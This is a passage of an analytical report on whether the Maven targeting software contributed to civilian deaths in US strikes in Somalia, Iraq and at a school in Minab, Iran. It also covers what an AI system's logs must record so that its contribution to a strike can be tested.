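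If the similarity is real, the recommendation mattered whether or not it came from a machine. An inquiry might then find that a strike would not have happened without the recommendation, which bears on whether the software contributed to the death. It might also find that the same recommendation from an analyst would have led to the same strike, which bears on whether replacing the software with a person would have prevented the death.

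### Why volunteers may mislead

In the robot and aircraft experiments, people answered before they heard the advice, but a reviewer in an operations room may see the software's label first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing overtrust by having people think before they see an AI's recommendation, and their own experiment already included such a step. The measured rates could therefore understate overtrust among reviewers who never formed an independent opinion.

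Experience with a reliable system could also raise the rates. The robot was right half the time, while an operator may have watched a system be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also note that their own test covered only wrong advice and could not measure what people do when a machine gives no alert. An investigator studying a missing warning therefore cannot use their numbers.

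Targeting is also usually done by a team, whereas these volunteers decided alone. A team might catch one person's mistake, but Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes research on flight crews in which automation weakened this protection. Crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often, and discussed the decision less, than crews with a paper checklist.

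Other differences would make operators less dependent on advice than volunteers. Operators have training, other sources of information and, in many cases, more than ten seconds. They also act under orders, and Kahn and colleagues note that if a procedure requires soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the commanders who adopted it, whatever bias the soldiers have.

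The aircraft test is also a poor guide to how people respond to language models. The adviser in the test gave only an identification, which people could check against the picture. A language model can summarise a file fluently but leave out the document that would have raised a doubt. An investigator cannot infer how often people would notice such an omission from the rate at which they accept a wrong label.

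An inquiry could run a closer experiment by giving the real file to reviewers from the same unit, half of them with the software's recommendation and half without. The reviewers would need to be unaware of the strike, and such people might be hard to find after a famous mistake.

### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Published tests of Maven measured the software's performance but not what its users did with the output. Pentagon figures that became public in 2024 show that Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* gives lower figures for the first models. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting that draws on the book, reports that these models detected less than 30% correctly in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less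 than 10%.

Some of Maven's errors are misses, and a launcher that nobody notices does not lead to a strike, so the 60% does not imply that 40% of strikes with Maven's help hit the wrong thing. The share of false labels among all labels also depends on how rare the targets are. In an invented example, software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are launchers. It finds six of the ten and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles, or about ten, for launchers, so only six of its 16 alerts are right.

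The software found 60% of the launchers regardless of what the reviewers do, but the share of strikes that are wrong depends on them. If they approve every alert, ten of the 16 strikes are wrong. If they approve the six real launchers and reject nine of the ten false alerts, one of the seven strikes is wrong.

The comparison with analysts is similarly limited because it scores the machine and a person separately. In practice, people work with the machine, and together they may do better or worse than either alone. The tests would be most useful to an investigator examining a strike from the early years, in similar terrain and weather.

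### The vehicle at Barisha

Accuracy tests would have counted Maven's detection of a vehicle during the 2019 Barisha raid as a success. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that human observers had missed the vehicle and that most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm.

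The case for calling the software a but-for cause is unusually strong here because the observers had already missed the vehicle. In most strikes, somebody could argue that an analyst would have found the target anyway. The case is still not conclusive, since the observers might have seen the vehicle a minute later, or a helicopter crew might have. The commander's decision was also a but-for cause, but it is less well documented. No published source establishes whether Maven's label included more than "vehicle", whether the commander knew that software had made the detection, or what else made the vehicle seem dangerous.

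Shabibi combines Barakat's interviews with the American broadcaster NPR and the account in Manson's book of Maven's role. The place and the order of events fit, but an investigator would want to confirm from the recordings that both sources describe the same vehicle.

Maven's role became public only in 2026. NPR's reporters had published Barakat's story in December 2019 and challenged the military's denial in 2023, before outsiders knew that software was involved. Accounts of other old cases that do not mention AI may also have been published before its role was disclosed.

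### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. A study that Shabibi published with Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026 compares American strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports the study's counts, which readers can use to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
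|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths was associated with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are associated with the larger number of strikes, and about 19 with the higher number of deaths per strike.

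This distinction would greatly affect a finding about one death. Suppose, unrealistically, that Maven was the only thing that changed. If it caused both the extra strikes and the extra harm per strike, the probability of necessity for a typical death in the later period would be 54/79, or about 0.68. If it caused only the extra harm per strike, and commanders would have ordered just as many strikes without it, the probability would be 19/79, or about 0.24.

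Chance could explain the increase in the share of harmful strikes. The fractions correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153. By a standard statistical test, a difference this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

#### How firm the counts are

Airwars compiles its Somalia records from official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars also uses military documents that journalists obtained under freedom of information law. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* grades a report of civilian deaths as "fair" if it has at least two credible sources and American forces were probably or certainly active nearby, and as "confirmed" if a military has accepted responsibility.

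Airwars put the toll in those two grades at 91 to 167 civilians, while the American military had confirmed five deaths. Common Dreams gives nearly the same Airwars range, 92 to 167, for the whole period since 2007. The Maven study's minimum is 104 for only four of those years, so the study must have used newer records or included incidents that Airwars considers less certain. That need not bias the comparison if the study applied the same rule to both periods. But if reporters and monitors paid more attention to Somalia as the bombing increased, more of the weaker reports would come from the later years, which would bias the comparison.

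The date that divides the periods also matters. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* includes an explosion on December 6, 2017. According to Amnesty International, it was a strike on a vehicle carrying fighters and killed five civilians, but US Africa Command denied making any strike in the area that day. Moving five deaths from the earlier period to the later one would turn a threefold rise into a fourfold one, and moving five the other way would reduce it to a two-and-a-half-fold one.

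#### What else changed

The American rules for strikes in Somalia changed about eight months before Maven arrived. In 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". According to The Nation, Africa Command could then attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before, the person also had to threaten the United States. Fewer agencies had to review a strike. Bot Mutiny adds that commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also reports that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military came to use more private contractors.

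Any of these changes, which Shabibi's study acknowledges, could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. They also make the before-and-after comparison less clear, because roughly the last eight months of the "before" period already fell under the new rules. Common Dreams counted 48 strikes during President Obama's eight years in office. If its count is comparable with Airwars', at least 16 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, after Obama left office and before Maven arrived. Because Airwars dates its records, a researcher could divide them at the change of rules as well as at Maven's arrival and see which was followed by the larger rise.

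Later years suggest that the rules affected the number of strikes more than Maven did. President Biden ordered 51 in four years, fewer than the 63 that Trump ordered in 2019 alone, although the Pentagon was expanding Maven during Biden's term. After Trump returned and loosened the rules again, strikes rose to 124 in 2025, and DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports another 68 by June 23, 2026. If Maven's presence had been enough to drive up the number of strikes, that number should have stayed high under Biden. This is not a clean test either, because the military has not published how much it used Maven in Somalia in any of those years.

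Maven and the new rules could also have increased strikes in combination. Software that finds more suspected fighters adds few strikes if commanders may attack only those who threaten the United States. Under the looser rules, the military would have considered many more of the people the software found to be lawful targets. The software and the rules could then each have been a but-for cause of the same strike.

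Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that conclusion, but they also cannot show that Maven increased harm, because nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes it assisted. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no strike data to support this. The study calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases.

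To link Maven to a particular death in Somalia, investigators would have to look at the individual files. At least one file from the later period is public. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon investigation that acknowledged that a 2018 drone strike killed a woman and a child. Such a file would help establish Maven's role only if the investigators had recorded whether it was running and what it displayed. The military's answers about the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi suggest that it may not always have this information.

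If the military recorded Maven's use, researchers could compare assisted and unassisted strikes in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to check that commanders had not reserved the software for the hardest or easiest targets. This comparison may no longer be possible in large American campaigns. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which leaves very few unassisted strikes for comparison.

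## What several kinds of evidence show about the school strike in Minab

One of those strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Four months later it was still the deadliest reported strike of the conflict, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). A good deal is known about it from satellite pictures, video, lists of names and anonymous officials. The US military holds the machine records and the interviews with those involved but has not published them.

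### The strike and the number of dead

American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., while children were in class. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three outside experts, published its findings on September 17. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The first missile hit the lower floor. Soon afterwards, the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next door.

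If the mission is right, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the error happened before launch, when the building became a target. Amnesty International also concluded that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the base.

The American government took much longer to acknowledge whose missiles they were. President Trump told reporters in March that he thought Iran had done it, although Reuters (2026) had reported on March 5 that American military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. On May 19 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Officials later told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff had known within hours.

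The best available toll is 157 dead, 123 of them children. EconoTimes attributes the first number to the UN mission, and *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* (Zhang, 2026) gives the second. Airwars reached the same two numbers by identifying each of the dead by name, and found that every child was 13 or younger. The mission could have used the Airwars list, so the match may not be independent confirmation. Other accounts of the mission's report imply 156 deaths. For example, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Naharnet, 2026) reports at least 178 deaths from two strikes together, and 22 of those were in the strike on the town of Lamerd.

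Earlier figures were mostly higher because officials announced totals before anyone had published a full list of names. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iranian officials said in March that the strike had killed 168 children, according to Reuters, but Iranian state media gave 168 as the total number of deaths, so somebody had probably reported the total as the number of children. Amnesty's statement exists in two versions, one with 156 deaths and another with 168. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.

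### A naval base that had become a school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 the school apparently had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military.

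In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 GAO, the congressional auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, so a record nine years out of date was not unusual for this system.

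The note is strong evidence that somebody in American intelligence had the information, but the published accounts don't quote it. If the analyst wrote that the building was now a school, the site would have come off the target list had the note reached the database, according to military experts who spoke to Albergotti. The missing connection would then be a but-for cause of the deaths. If the note mentioned only new walls, it might have been less likely to get the site removed.

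The story of the note also probably comes from a single Bloomberg article. Torpey credits it to Bloomberg. The Decoder credits it to the Los Angeles Times, but also mentions that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, gave its response to Bloomberg, which suggests that the Los Angeles Times was carrying Bloomberg's article.

#### How old the pictures were

The dates cast doubt on the claim in several accounts that outdated satellite pictures were a separate cause of the strike. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery, which would put it in about 2019. The school had its walls by 2017 and its playground by 2018, so a picture from 2019 should have shown both.

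The reported age of the military's picture may be approximate, and the picture may have been less clear than the commercial one. But if the dates are right, the people who looked at it did not recognise a school, and a newer picture might not have helped. That would fit what Albergotti's sources thought, which was that analysts had missed subtle changes.

### Who has blamed what

People with different levels of access to the inquiry have offered different explanations of the strike at different stages.

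| Date in 2026 | Who | Explanation | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Officials in early press reports | New technology was an unlikely cause | An inquiry that had only just begun |
| March 18 | Albergotti's sources | Analysts missed changes in the pictures and public information about the school | Knowledge of normal practice and of parts of the campaign |
| September 18 | Officials involved in the Pentagon's review, speaking to Bloomberg | Maven recommended the site and some staff trusted Maven too much; the intelligence and pictures were also bad | The unpublished review |
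| September 18 | Palantir | There is no evidence that its software was at fault | Its knowledge of its own product |
| October 23 | David Petraeus, the retired general | A human made the final decision | His experience of command |

The September officials' account deserves more weight than the early denials because they were closest to the evidence. Albergotti's sources mostly described how the military would normally handle such a target. They did not know, for example, whether anyone had asked for a computer to compare old and new pictures. Yet Albergotti, writing less than three weeks after the strike, treated the suspicion that AI was involved as already disproved.

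The September account also warrants caution. Torpey and EconoTimes rely on the same Bloomberg investigation, so they don't confirm it. Torpey's headline attributes the finding to "Pentagon investigators", while his text attributes it to officials involved in the review. Those officials may have been describing a written conclusion or giving their own opinions. Anyone loyal to Central Command would have a motive to blame a contractor's product. Palantir has the opposite motive, and it employs several former senior officers, some of whom hold high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

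The accounts disagree less than they first appear to. The September officials also blamed bad intelligence and old pictures, so they accept most of what Albergotti's sources said. Petraeus's statement is compatible with both accounts. The two accounts differ mainly on whether Maven changed what people did with a record that was already wrong.

In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) thinks the early debate missed this question because reporters and members of Congress were asking whether Claude had chosen the school. He points out that the targeting ran on Maven and that "Nobody was arguing about Maven." His complaint is fair, although Claude was part of Maven at the time and nobody has published what Claude did with the Minab file.

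### Would planners have attacked the school without Maven?

According to the September account, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The record was therefore wrong before Maven received it. Albergotti's sources thought the base had probably been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

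This suggests that American forces would probably have attacked the site eventually anyway. The length of the Iran campaign makes that even more likely. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted".

But the missiles killed so many children because they arrived on a school morning in the opening hours of a war. An attack a week later, or at night, might have destroyed an empty building. The recommendation could therefore have been necessary for the deaths even though it was not necessary for the destruction of the school. An inquiry would miss this if it considered only whether the school would have been hit anyway.

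A simple model gives some idea of what investigators would have to show. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose that without Maven they could have struck only N of these, and that the rest would have dropped out at random. The probability of necessity (PN), meaning the chance that the school would not have been a first-day target without Maven, would be

PN = 1 − N / 1,000

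| Targets possible on the first day without Maven | PN |
|---|---|
| 900 | 0.10 |
| 700 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.70 |

Under a "more likely than not" standard, Maven would need to have more than doubled the number of first-day targets. That is possible, because Torpey reports that the software reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. But planners had prepared many of the targets years earlier, and if they had needed a shorter list, they would have kept the targets they thought most important rather than cutting at random. A Revolutionary Guard naval base was probably among those, so the real probability may be well below the model's estimate. Only prewar plans that show the site's priority could settle this.

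Even if the probability of necessity (PN) is low, the recommendation may be an actual cause in Halpern's sense. If the September officials are right, the site reached the first day's list through Maven, so planners who might otherwise have chosen it by hand did not need to.

#### The base and the building

What Maven recommended is also unclear. The base next to the school was a separate target, and American forces hit many of its structures that morning. Maven may have recommended the whole site as one entry, and a person may then have assigned coordinates to each building. In that case the software would have contributed to an attack on the base, and the school would have become a target when somebody treated it as one of the base's buildings.

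Alternatively, the school may have had its own record and been ranked separately in Maven, in which case the software would have contributed much more directly. Torpey's account refers to the "Minab site", which fits both versions. Maven's output from before the strike, together with a record of who entered the coordinates, would show which is correct.

### The warning that Maven did not give

The most specific form of "overreliance" the officials described was that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence on a target. It is unclear why they expected this. When no warning appeared, they could have assumed the record was sound. This is different from accepting a recommendation too readily, which "overreliance" could also mean.

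Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the software malfunctioned, but its design may still have contributed, as with Aegis on the Vincennes. A program that ranks a site for attack without showing how old its record is can mislead people who assume that somebody has checked the record.

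After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already found some anomalies. A warning was therefore technically possible, but an earlier version might not have saved the school. The analyst's note was in a tool that had no connection to the target database, and Maven may not have had access to the note. Software that compared the record only with other military records might have flagged nothing because they all contained the same error.

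Engineers could test this by giving the new features the Minab file as it stood on February 27 and seeing whether a warning appears. They could then repeat the test with the analyst's note added, and again with the school's entry on Google Maps. If the software flagged the site only after they added the note, the missing connection between databases would matter more than the missing feature. No published account mentions such a test.

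It is harder to establish what the users would have done otherwise. Their expectation was a but-for cause only if someone skipped a check because they trusted Maven to make it, and that check could have revealed the school. In their published remarks, the officials do not identify anyone who did this. Investigators would have to ask each reviewer what they believed Maven checked and compare the answers with the training material.

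### Did speed remove a check that would have caught the error?

Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day left reviewers less time for additional confirmations. Their account does not show which check reviewers left out, or whether it would have caught the error.

| Check | Did it take place? | Would it have revealed the school? | Could speed explain its absence or failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
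| Correcting the database after the 2019 note | No | Probably | No; staff had more than six years |
| Optional vetting by intelligence agencies | Unknown | Perhaps, if they looked beyond the database | Unknown |
| Last review, normally 24 to 48 hours before an attack | Unknown | Perhaps, with recent pictures or an internet search | Possibly |
| Computer comparison of old and new pictures | Unknown | Only with an old picture from before the conversion | Possibly |
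| Review by a civilian-harm team | No | Probably | Partly; staff cuts are a better explanation |

The computer comparison might not have helped, because the school probably changed little after 2018. If the old picture came from 2019, comparing it with one from 2026 might have revealed nothing suspicious. An ordinary internet search, which takes a minute or two, would have been more useful.

Vetting should have been the strongest of the checks. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. If it did, and the agencies approved the school, speed is a poor explanation for the strike, because a full check also failed.

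Speed may explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last days before the strike, but it cannot explain why the record stayed wrong from 2017 to 2026. People also chose that speed, since the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which Maven made easier to prepare. Both the demand and the software could be but-for causes of a rushed review.

#### The missing civilian-harm team

The clearest evidence of a missing check concerns the staff responsible for preventing civilian deaths. According to Torpey, these teams across the Department of Defense had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site until the missiles were in the air.

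The numbers are consistent with other evidence. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for this work under President Biden, and a fall from 166 to 20 is a reduction of 88%. Finley (2026) notes in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* that the Associated Press had also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

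A hypothetical workload shows why the cuts could have mattered. If a basic check for schools and hospitals took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten people working about 17 hours each could have finished in the last two days before the attack, but one person could not have.

This makes the cuts a plausible but-for cause, but no published source establishes that the team of ten would have checked every target on the list, or that its members would have looked at anything except the same faulty database. A search for the school's name or its location on a map would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the error. To show whether the team would have caught it, the military would need to disclose what these teams did before earlier campaigns and how often their objections removed a target.

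The staff cuts and the software may also have combined to cause the deaths. The military was preparing more targets per hour with fewer people to check them for civilians. Either restoring the team or preparing targets more slowly might have saved the school. If so, neither decision alone would fully explain the deaths.

### Blame the Pentagon or blame AI?

In April, before the reports about Maven's recommendation, Crootof made the best-known case against blaming the software. She argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed and would have been so with or without AI. She compares Minab with the attacks in Kunduz and Kabul, where people made similar mistakes without any program recommending the target. The military had since developed ways to prevent such mistakes, including specialist staff and a plan for using AI to reduce risk, but by her account Hegseth then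 abandoned them.

Much of the later evidence supports her. The false record, the note that nobody passed on and the reduction in staff were all institutional failures. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Blaming AI could let the officials who made these decisions escape responsibility.

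One of her examples is wrong. An operator on the Vincennes mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but she attributes the label to the ship's Aegis system and calls automation bias a primary cause of the shootdown. The correction supports her main argument, because the error was made by a person. It also shows how easily people attribute a label to a computer because they saw it on a computer's screen.

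"Blame the Pentagon, not AI" mistakenly presents the two as alternatives. The Pentagon chose to buy Maven, decided what data to give it and set the pace at which people used it. If those choices were bad, they did their damage partly through the software. Crootof accepts most of this in the article and warns that AI can magnify old kinds of error and spread them faster. Her argument is convincing about who should answer for the deaths, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the software out of the inquiry.

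Two former officials who spoke to O'Connor in November gave reasons to keep considering AI as a possible contributor. Steven Feldstein, formerly of the State Department, said that machines now combine so much of the intelligence that design flaws can easily have outsized effects. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thought AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. If the Pentagon never asked Palantir for a warning about outdated records, the missing warning was a failure of both procurement and design.

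The UN mission could assign responsibility to the United States without knowing what Maven had displayed. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the attack was a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In its view, this failure "went beyond mere negligence" because those directing the strikes were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

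That finding is hard to reconcile with the accounts of a note that never reached the planners, who may have known that their records were often old without knowing that this one was wrong. Some lawyers would call an attack on that basis reckless, and others would call it negligent. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, so it had to judge what American officers knew without hearing from them. Its witnesses, satellite pictures and weapons analysis are strong evidence of what hit the school but weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind.

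### What the Pentagon has not published

Bloomberg's sources said in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation, and gave this as its reason for not publicly answering more than 120 House Democrats who had asked in March what Maven and other AI tools had done. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings again on July 13. That month The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike.

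The findings were still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on November 26, more than three weeks after the midterm elections of November 3, so the election cannot fully explain the delay. The administration did have an obvious reason to hold back a damaging report until after the vote. According to O'Connor, even Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats.

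The Pentagon's handling of airstrikes in Yemen suggests that an official account of Minab could take a long time and might not mention software. In August 2026 The Associated Press obtained an unclassified assessment of three American strikes from April 2025, about 16 months earlier. In it, the Pentagon accepted that the strikes had "more likely than not" harmed civilians and counted 153 dead. At the same pace, a similar document on Minab would appear in mid-2027, and it could acknowledge the deaths without explaining why the school was on the list.

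No outside body seems able to force an answer. The UN mission reported to the Human Rights Council, but it cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Trump said in a television interview that he doubts anybody will ever be able to say what happened.

As of December 2026, the public case that Maven contributed to the deaths still depends on anonymous descriptions of a report that outsiders cannot read. The descriptions are specific enough to make it likely that Maven contributed in some way, but they don't establish whether it ranked the school or only the base, whether anyone vetted the target, or how long the last reviewer spent on it. If the military kept the system's records, it could use them to determine what Maven ranked.

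## What a system must record for its contribution to be tested

In at least one earlier case, the US military has said it cannot tell whether its software contributed to a death. A strike in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student who was standing next to a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Despite what it called a "comprehensive internal investigation", US Central Command told Airwars and The Independent that it had "no way of knowing" whether Maven had assisted the strike.

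In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, takes this to mean that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That may go too far. The command could have a full file on the car and all of Maven's output from that night, but no record connecting the two. An investigator would still be unable to tell whether Maven contributed to the strike.

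The command also said it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm. Maven could still have contributed, because even a correct detection of the car could be a but-for cause of al-Rawi's death. A log that recorded only malfunctions would omit such a detection.

### Eight things to record

Mahale ends his paper on causal attribution with 12 requirements for the records of AI systems that work in several steps. He wrote them for civilian systems under the European Union's AI Act, which exempts military ones. But he derived them from what a causal calculation needs, so most of them apply to targeting too.

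Mahale grades records by what an investigator can do with them. At the lowest level, the provider logs whatever it chooses. At the second, an investigator can put the steps behind a decision in order, which he says most monitoring software already allows. Investigators can determine which component caused an outcome only from the third level up, where they can rerun one step with a change and hold the rest fixed. The top level adds what the record needs to withstand hostile scrutiny, such as a named holder for every part of it.

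His specification says little about the people who use a system. A record for targeting would need to cover them as well:

1. An identifier that links the strike to every recommendation behind it. Each step needs its own number and the number of the step whose output it used. This settles whether the software took part at all. Strikes that people planned without software need an entry too, because a blank could otherwise mean that nobody used the software or that nobody logged it. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced vision models for Maven, puts a standard disclosure on intelligence that AI generated. The label helps only if it stays with the product all the way to the strike order.

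2. The model's version and settings, including any threshold. These settle whether another version or threshold would have produced the same recommendation. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that a commercial supplier's update can change which errors a model makes and which requests it refuses. They want the military to control the versions and keep the logs itself, though they offer a design and no test of it.

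3. The inputs, with their source and the date somebody last checked them. These settle whether the error was in the data before the software received it. The log has to preserve the inputs as they stood at the time, since a database may change the next day.

4. The output, with its confidence score and the alternatives that the software ranked lower. This settles whether the output was wrong and how close the software came to a different one. If a site scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70, a small change in the data might have removed it from the list.

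5. What the screen showed. This settles whether the operator could have seen a reason for doubt. On the Vincennes, the Aegis tapes preserved the altitude but not what the senior officers had on their displays.

6. What the operator did: how long the file was open, what else they opened and which recommendations they rejected. This is the main evidence on whether the recommendation changed the decision. Without the rejections, nobody can calculate the approval rates that the probability of necessity requires.

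7. Each approval, with the material the approver received. This settles whether a later check could have stopped the strike, and whether the approver knew that a program had proposed the target.

8. Every later edit. This settles whether investigators are looking at the same file that the reviewer saw.

### Running the software again

With the first four items, engineers can replay a recommendation, meaning that they run the same software again on the recorded inputs. They would proceed roughly as follows:

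1. Install the same version with the same settings on the same kind of hardware.
2. Load the inputs as they stood before the strike.
3. Run the software many times without changing anything, and count how often the recorded output comes back.
4. Change one thing, such as adding a missing note to the site's record, and run it as many times again.
5. Pass the new output through the later software steps to see whether the site would still have reached a reviewer.

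The unchanged runs show how much the output varies by itself. If the recommendation disappears in 5% of them, its disappearance in 6% of runs after a change is very weak evidence that the change had an effect. Mahale would not report any effect smaller than this background variation.

When engineers replay a system's run, they also have to avoid repeating any step that acts on the world, such as sending coordinates to an aircraft. Mahale's specification requires each tool to carry a label showing whether it takes such actions, and the replay to log every step it blocks.

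#### Why language models are harder to replay

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token and usually picks one at random. Engineers can fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices, or set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token, but neither guarantees that the same prompt will produce the same text. Mahale cites a 2025 experiment in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd.

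The cause was that servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. When the experimenters used software that did the arithmetic the same way for any batch, all 1,000 answers matched.

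Mahale recommends software that produces consistent results. Du and Chen do not think it is enough, and they rerun requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Their replays match one another but may not match the original output, because the server was probably handling many requests at once on the day of the attack. Nobody can recreate that batch unless the system logged it. The safest course is to install the consistent software before it is needed.

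A different graphics processor or a newer version of the supporting software can change the output, so the log must identify both. For Minab, engineers would need the exact version of Claude that Maven was using in February, but the Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude.

#### Keeping the random choices the same

If the model chose its tokens at random, engineers who rerun it with a step altered need to reuse the original random numbers. Otherwise they may attribute a later step's effect to a step that had none, as in Mahale's four-step chain. Mahale calculates each number from the identifiers of the run and the step, because a generator that simply produces numbers in sequence would give every later step the wrong number if the altered run skipped a step. Engineers can easily include this when they design a system, but they cannot add it afterwards.

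Even with the same random numbers, the altered run can drift away from the original for no good reason. Suppose that a model is about to describe a site, and that adding an analyst's note changes its probabilities like this:

| | "Depot" | "Store" | "Clinic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| With the note | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each word a share of that range, in order. In the original run, "depot" covers everything up to 0.5, so a draw of 0.45 produces "depot". In the altered run, "store" covers 0.4 to 0.7, so the same draw produces "store", even though the note did not make "store" more likely. The two runs produce the same word for 80% of draws, while with the best possible method they would match on 90%.

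The problem is far worse with a realistic vocabulary. Mahale compared the methods at a level of difference where the best one agrees 82% of the time. Simply sharing the draws gave 41% agreement in one test with 32 possible tokens, and less than 1% in the worst case with 100,000 tokens. The best method needs the original probabilities for every token, so the system has to store them or be able to recalculate them exactly. Mahale used artificial probabilities and has not run any of this on a language model, and no provider has tried to meet his specification.

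### Making changes to the log detectable

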